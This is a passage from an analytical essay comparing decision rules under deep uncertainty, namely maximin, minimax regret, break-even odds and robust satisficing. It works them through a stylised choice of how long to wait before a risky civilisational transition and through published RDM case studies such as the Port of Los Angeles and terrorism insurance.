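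Maximin is the rule of picking the policy with the best worst result, without considering regret. Launching at once gives a 50% chance of success in every future. Waits of 10, 20 and 40 years all do worst in B, where they give chances of 42%, 33% and 17%. A planner using maximin therefore launches at once, and would do so even if B were one future in a thousand. B is so dangerous that any delay lowers the chance of success there, so planning for the worst means not waiting, although people usually associate it with delay. To avoid the lower chances that waiting gives in B, the planner accepts a 50% chance in D, where 97% was possible.

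### Two opposite failures behind one date

The 20-year wait has almost the same regret in A and B. In A it is 71 years too short, and the launch carries a 27% risk. In B it is 20 years too long, and the civilisation has a 55% chance of losing everything before the launch. Minimax regret often leads to a balance like this, because a longer wait would reduce one regret and increase the other.

A and B have the same speed of safety research, so only the background hazard separates the two failures. With research this slow and a regret limit of 0.05, a 20-year wait is too short if the hazard is below 0.0044 a year and too long if it is above 0.023. For a 10-year wait, the limits are 0.0077 and 0.034. Doubling the wait therefore lowers the range of acceptable hazards. A planner who knew only that 20 years was the robust choice might not realise that when the hazard is between 0.023 and 0.034,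 a 20-year wait is too long but a 10-year wait is still acceptable.

Anyone who reads all the columns of the table can see this without a map, though not if the table has 1,000 futures.

The choice of 20 years also depends on only two of the futures, A and B. Without B, the minimax-regret choice is 40 years, and without A it is 10. Removing C or D doesn't change the choice. A failure map depends on the ranges the analyst chooses too, but a reader who thinks B is impossible can cross out that part of the map and keep the rest.

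Because regret depends on which policies are available, options that nobody chooses can also affect the result. If no institution could hold a pause for longer than 20 years, the 10-year wait's regret in A would fall from 0.260 to 0.088. Its largest regret would then be smaller than the 20-year wait's, and the minimax-regret choice would switch from 20 years to 10, even though neither wait's chance of success had changed in any future.

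### What is worth learning

The contrast between A and B suggests that planners should try to learn the hazard before choosing how long to wait. If the two futures are equally likely and planners must choose one of the four waits without knowing which future they are in, the best choice is 10 years, with an average chance of success of 52.3%. If they could find out first, they would wait 40 years in A and launch at once in B, which would raise the average by 13.5 percentage points, to 65.8%.

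If the possible futures are C and D instead, knowing which one will occur is worth nothing, because 20 years is the best of the four waits in both. Even if any date could be chosen, knowing would add at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet C has ten times D's hazard and half its research speed, so the size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to how much it matters.

Decision analysts have long calculated the value of information in this way without a failure map, but the calculation requires probabilities. A map gives a rougher guide before those are available, since information is most useful when planners could use it to work out which side of a failure boundary they are on. The map doesn't make that information any easier to get, and the yearly risk of extinction is very hard to observe.

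### Break-even odds

A failure region matters to a decision only if it is likely enough. Suppose a policy does worse than an alternative by an amount L inside the region and better by an amount G outside it. The two policies are equally good when the probability of the region is

p* = G / (G + L)

Compared with launching at once, a 20-year wait loses 0.174 in B and gains 0.211 in A. If these are the only two possibilities, the two options break even when the probability of B is 55% (p*). Planners who think B is less likely than that should prefer to wait. Planners can agree on which option is better without agreeing on a probability, as long as their estimates are all on the same side of 55%.

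The gain is larger in the other futures. The break-even probability of B is 60% if the alternative is C, and 73% if it is D. The break-even stays between 55% and 73% no matter how people divide the remaining probability among A, C and D. They have to argue about that division only if they put the probability of B in that range.

Comparing two policies can still mislead, because the better one may not be the best available. When any of the four waits can be chosen and only A and B are possible, the best choice changes as follows.

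| Probability of B | Best of the four waits |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 40 years |
| 40% to 48% | 20 years |
| 48% to 61% | 10 years |
| Above 61% | None |

If A and B are the only possible futures, the minimax-regret choice, a 20-year wait, is best for just a narrow range of odds between them. It does better when C and D are also possible, since 20 years is nearly ideal in both. At even odds across all four futures, it gives the highest average chance of success, 69.3%. But someone who is fairly sure the world is either A or B would probably do better with a different wait.

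Lempert shows a larger chart of this type, from a study of the Colorado River basin that used 24,000 futures. The analysts grouped the futures into scenarios by how much the river's management would have to change. Each axis is the probability of one scenario, and the areas show where current management is best and where transformative policies may be needed. People with different expectations can each find their own probabilities on the same chart.

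### A port and an insurance law

The Port of Los Angeles faced a similar question of whether to act early or wait. *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller, 2012) examines whether the port should strengthen a container terminal against extreme sea levels at its next upgrade. The extra spending would be wasted if the sea rose slowly, but without it, frequent flooding would force the port to replace the terminal early.

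Strengthening was assumed to add 1% to the cost of the upgrade, and it paid for itself in 173 of the 500 futures analyzed. Scenario discovery found a box defined by three conditions: an early and rapid acceleration in sea-level rise, a terminal that stays in use for more than 50 years, and an increase of about 3% in the spread of short-term sea levels around the yearly average. Strengthening paid off in 109 of the 113 futures in the box, which gives a density of 96% and a coverage of 63%.

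The break-even probability for this box was about 7%. The researchers estimated how likely the box was only after calculating this threshold. Two sets of sea-level projections gave the first condition probabilities of 14% and 16%. For the whole box to reach 7%, the other two conditions would each need a probability of about 67%. The port had never kept a terminal that long, and the change in short-term sea levels was at the high end of the evidence. The researchers concluded that the port could reasonably leave the terminal as it was.

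Lempert and colleagues then did the analysis in the usual order, starting with probabilities for the uncertain inputs, and reached the same recommendation. Even for a terminal that lasted 100 years, strengthening had at most a 16% chance of paying off. The failure map therefore didn't improve the decision, but it did show that the decision depended mainly on the quantities scientists understood least, which the standard analysis had combined with much better evidence. They acknowledge that the standard analysis is more streamlined when decision-makers trust the probabilities.

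*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the study, compares the consequences of misjudging which uncertainties are deep. Treating a well-understood quantity as deeply uncertain mostly wastes computing time, while the opposite mistake may produce a policy that fails under conditions nobody explored.

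The 7% threshold still depends on an assumption about probabilities, because the researchers calculated it by averaging the savings inside and outside the box with equal weight on every sampled future. Break-even odds for a delay policy also depend on how cases are weighted, because a failure region contains both mild and severe ones. If the hazard in B were 5% a year instead of 4%, the break-even probability for the 20-year wait would fall from 55% to 48%. An analyst should therefore report a range of break-even odds for any large region.

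In another case, a failure map contradicted estimates by the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury that a federal guarantee for insurers that covered terrorism would cost taxpayers money. Congress created the guarantee after the attacks of September 2001 and debated in 2007 whether to renew it. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack.

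RAND researchers varied 17 uncertain quantities in thousands of model runs. Lempert and colleagues write that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee, which Congress renewed, saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. Assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the official conclusion.

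The RAND researchers were reporting their own success. An ordinary sensitivity test on that one assumption would probably have shown the same thing, though someone would first have had to pick it out from the other 16. The comparison was also with a single best estimate, which is easier to improve on than a robust optimum.

### Disagreement about values

Minimax regret treats A and B as two things that might be true, but for some of the people involved, the difference between them is partly moral. With slow safety research, the best wait is 91 years for someone who uses the survival view's hazard of 0.001, as in A, and about three years for someone who uses the person-affecting view's 0.025. A 20-year wait has a regret of 0.172 on the survival view and 0.064 on the person-affecting view.

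These two people may disagree without being uncertain about anything. More research on wars and pandemics won't settle their disagreement, and a date in between would be a compromise between their views rather than a hedge against uncertainty. A planner who saw only "20 years" could not tell whether it was a compromise or a hedge. On a failure map, each person can see where their own view falls and what the other objects to.

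The odds needed to justify an immediate launch also depend on the value placed on success. If V is 1,400 years, an immediate launch is better than a 20-year wait only if B is at least 58% likely, with A as the alternative. If V is 100 years, the figure rises to 92%, because the 20 years of ordinary life before the launch count for much more relative to success. If V is below about 79 years, the wait is better even in B, so no odds would justify an immediate launch.

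People who define failure differently also find it in different places. The 20-year wait fails only in B if the target is a 70% chance of success, but it also fails in A if the regret limit is 0.1. To produce a single ranking, analysts would have to choose one of these standards before the discussion began.

### Whether people decide better with failure scenarios

All of this assumes that people understand the scenarios and use them sensibly. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested this with two experiments and a set of interviews. In the experiments, people judged scenarios produced by scenario discovery. For some of these, an algorithm had rotated the parameters, combining them to get a simpler and more accurate description. People preferred the rotated versions mainly when the combined parameters were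 similar in kind. Hazard and the speed of safety progress are both yearly rates, so people would probably accept their ratio, h/r.

The experts interviewed found scenarios from traditional, qualitative methods easier to understand and more useful for defining a problem at the start. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices. This evidence is useful but limited, because Parker and colleagues measured what people preferred and found helpful, and people can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

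In an experiment by Gong and others, which Lempert summarises, participants managed a simulated fishery with several conflicting objectives and many possible policies. Only 5% of the policies were robust to the worst cases. Participants who received scenarios chose robust policies more often, and paid more attention to bad outcomes, than those who received forecasts.

That supports using scenarios if robust choices are better, which is the point in dispute. The experiment also compared scenarios with forecasts, so it doesn't show how people given a failure map would do compared with people given the minimax-regret policy.

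### Trading average results for a better worst case

Supporters of robust methods usually recommend less caution than maximin requires. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. Suppose a planner thinks A is 75% likely and B 25%. Waiting 40 years gives a 65.5% chance of success on average but only 17% in B, while waiting 20 years gives 61.5% on average and 33% in B. By choosing the shorter wait, the planner gives up 4 percentage points on average to gain about 15 in the worst case.

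Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three forms of robustness on a simulated lake. Pollution brings economic benefits, but above an unknown level it abruptly and badly damages the lake. They used a set of alternative probability distributions rather than a single one, and found robust strategies preferable to maximising expected utility when potentially catastrophic effects were deeply uncertain.

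Like the transition, the lake has a threshold that nobody can locate beforehand. But a town can avoid the danger by polluting less, while a civilisation faces danger whether it launches or waits. A precautionary rule against the dangerous step would protect the lake but could be fatal in B. The model is also highly simplified, and which strategy comes out best depends partly on how much one minds a bad worst case.

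Someone who only wants to maximise the chance of success would reject the trade in the example above. The average of 65.5% already includes the poor result in B, so anyone who makes a further allowance for it is counting the same danger twice. If the odds are little more than a guess, a defender of robustness can fairly reply that the figures of 75% and 25% are too unreliable to justify a 40-year wait. If B's true probability is above 40%, the 20-year wait is also better on average.

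### The case for choosing an optimum

A failure map does not choose a policy, and people who agree on every boundary in it can still want different dates. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the developers of RDM as saying that the method does not determine the best strategy. Eventually, though, someone has to write a date or a rule into a law or treaty, and a ranking of policies at least produces one.

A person with definite beliefs also does not need the map. Someone who thinks B is 45% likely and A 55% can calculate that 20 years is the best of the four waits, and knowing the shape of the failure regions would not change this. On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome similarly advises making the best estimates one can and maximising expected value.

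Being unsure of the probability doesn't obviously strengthen the case for robustness. Suppose a planner finds 30% and 60% equally plausible as the probability of B. The average is 45%, so the planner still has a definite probability. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this argument to the statistician Leonard Savage and take it seriously.

The argument works much less well for a group. If one planner is confident in 30% and another in 60%, the first should want a 40-year wait and the second a 10-year wait. Neither has a reason to adopt 45% as a belief, though they might accept it as a compromise. Break-even odds are most useful here because they show how far each planner's estimate would have to move.

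Worst-case rules can also give better policies than maximin did when it chose among fixed waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), cited by Gan, show that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. Such a limit is much closer to a usable regulation than a set of boxes is.

This weakens the objection that worst-case rules are too extreme to follow. Launching at once was the maximin choice because the only alternatives were fixed waits, which couldn't be adjusted in response to the danger in B. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about how people will learn. It might not protect against other unknowns, such as how productive safety research is, which is the uncertainty in Gan's model.

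### Robust satisficing

Researchers who use RDM often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures. If good enough means at least a 70% chance of success, a 20-year wait qualifies in futures A, C and D. Waits of 10 and 40 years qualify in two futures each, and launching at once qualifies in none. The robust choice is therefore to wait 20 years.

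The best choice is very sensitive to the target. If the target is 50%, launching at once is best and meets it in all four futures. If the target is 80%, the 40-year wait is best.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule as applied to long-term policy. They see the appeal of robustness, since a policy that is best on one's favourite estimate may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. They also defend "good enough" over "best" by analogy with approval voting, mainly with an argument about the problem of vote-splitting.

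The four waits illustrate the problem. Suppose each future counts as one vote for the wait that does best in it. The 20-year wait wins with two votes, from C and D. Adding a 25-year wait, which hardly differs from the 20-year wait but does slightly better in D, takes away the vote from D and leaves four waits tied with one vote each. If each future instead counts as an approval of every wait with at least a 70% chance of success in it, adding the 25-year wait takes no approvals away from the 20-year wait.

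This defence works only with a fixed target. RDM usually defines "good enough" as low regret, so adding or removing an option can change which policies qualify. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophic risks. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. RDM's developers defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight.

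Dropping regret completely would be a mistake for delay policies. The 20-year wait in A meets a fixed target of 70% with a 71% chance of success, but a longer wait could have raised that chance to 88%.

A deeper objection is that robust satisficing may rely on hidden probabilities. To say that a policy is good enough in "most" futures, we have to decide how much each future counts. Counting each future once ranks policies the same way as assigning all futures equal probability and maximising the chance of a satisfactory result, so people who adopted the rule because they distrusted probabilities would still be using them.

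Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is to count the probability distributions that fit the evidence instead of counting futures. If the evidence is too vague to support any single distribution, none of them is the correct one, so a measure of how many favour a policy is not a probability. They are unsure how convincing this is, and it does not help someone who counts futures, because exactly one future will be the real one. They reach no firm verdict on the rule and note that other voting methods might be better than approval voting.

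Methods for deep uncertainty also have no record of long-term success, because they are recent and their long-term effects lie decades ahead. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* suggests a more modest defence, treating the methods as rules of thumb for institutions. Good rules of thumb save effort, suit people with limited abilities and sometimes beat complicated methods because they are less prone to overfitting. This defence is reasonable for flood walls and water plans, where institutions can learn which rules work, but a civilisation has no chance to learn this for a transition that happens only once.

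### Putting robustness into the search

An analyst can search for robust policies and then map where they fail, so the choice between a map and an optimum is partly artificial. Many-Objective Robust Decision Making, a common version of this approach, generates candidate policies with an optimisation algorithm, tests them in many futures, and applies scenario discovery to their failures.

Eker and Kwakkel identified a weakness in the original form of this method, which generates all the candidates for a single reference scenario. If an analyst took A as the reference, the search would return a 91-year wait, which has a regret of 0.475 in B. Testing would reveal the problem but could not produce a better candidate.

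Their remedy is to optimise for several scenarios. From a large sample, they keep the scenarios with poor outcomes, choose a small, varied set of these, and search for the best policies in each. They then test every candidate across a wider range of futures, using measures that include the largest regret. On the polluted lake problem, this gave more robust policies and more varied trade-offs than optimising for the reference scenario alone. They also warn against choosing the scenarios only from one policy's failure map, because other policies may fail in other scenarios.

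For the four futures, the same approach produces candidate waits of 91, 0, 17 and 23 years. The minimax-regret choice, a 20-year wait, is not among them because it is not the best wait in any of the futures. Its largest regret is 0.174, and two candidates come fairly close: the 17-year wait at 0.195 and the 23-year wait at 0.201. Full robust optimisation would find the 20-year wait by calculating robustness for every policy the algorithm tries. That takes almost no time with these formulas, but can take a very long time with a slow simulation.

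A search can find only policies in the set it is given. Among fixed waits, the lowest achievable maximum regret is about 0.17. The risk ceiling with a hazard signpost reduced maximum regret to 0.080, but an algorithm could have found that rule only if someone had included signposts in the set. The contrast between A and B on the failure map is a reason to include them.
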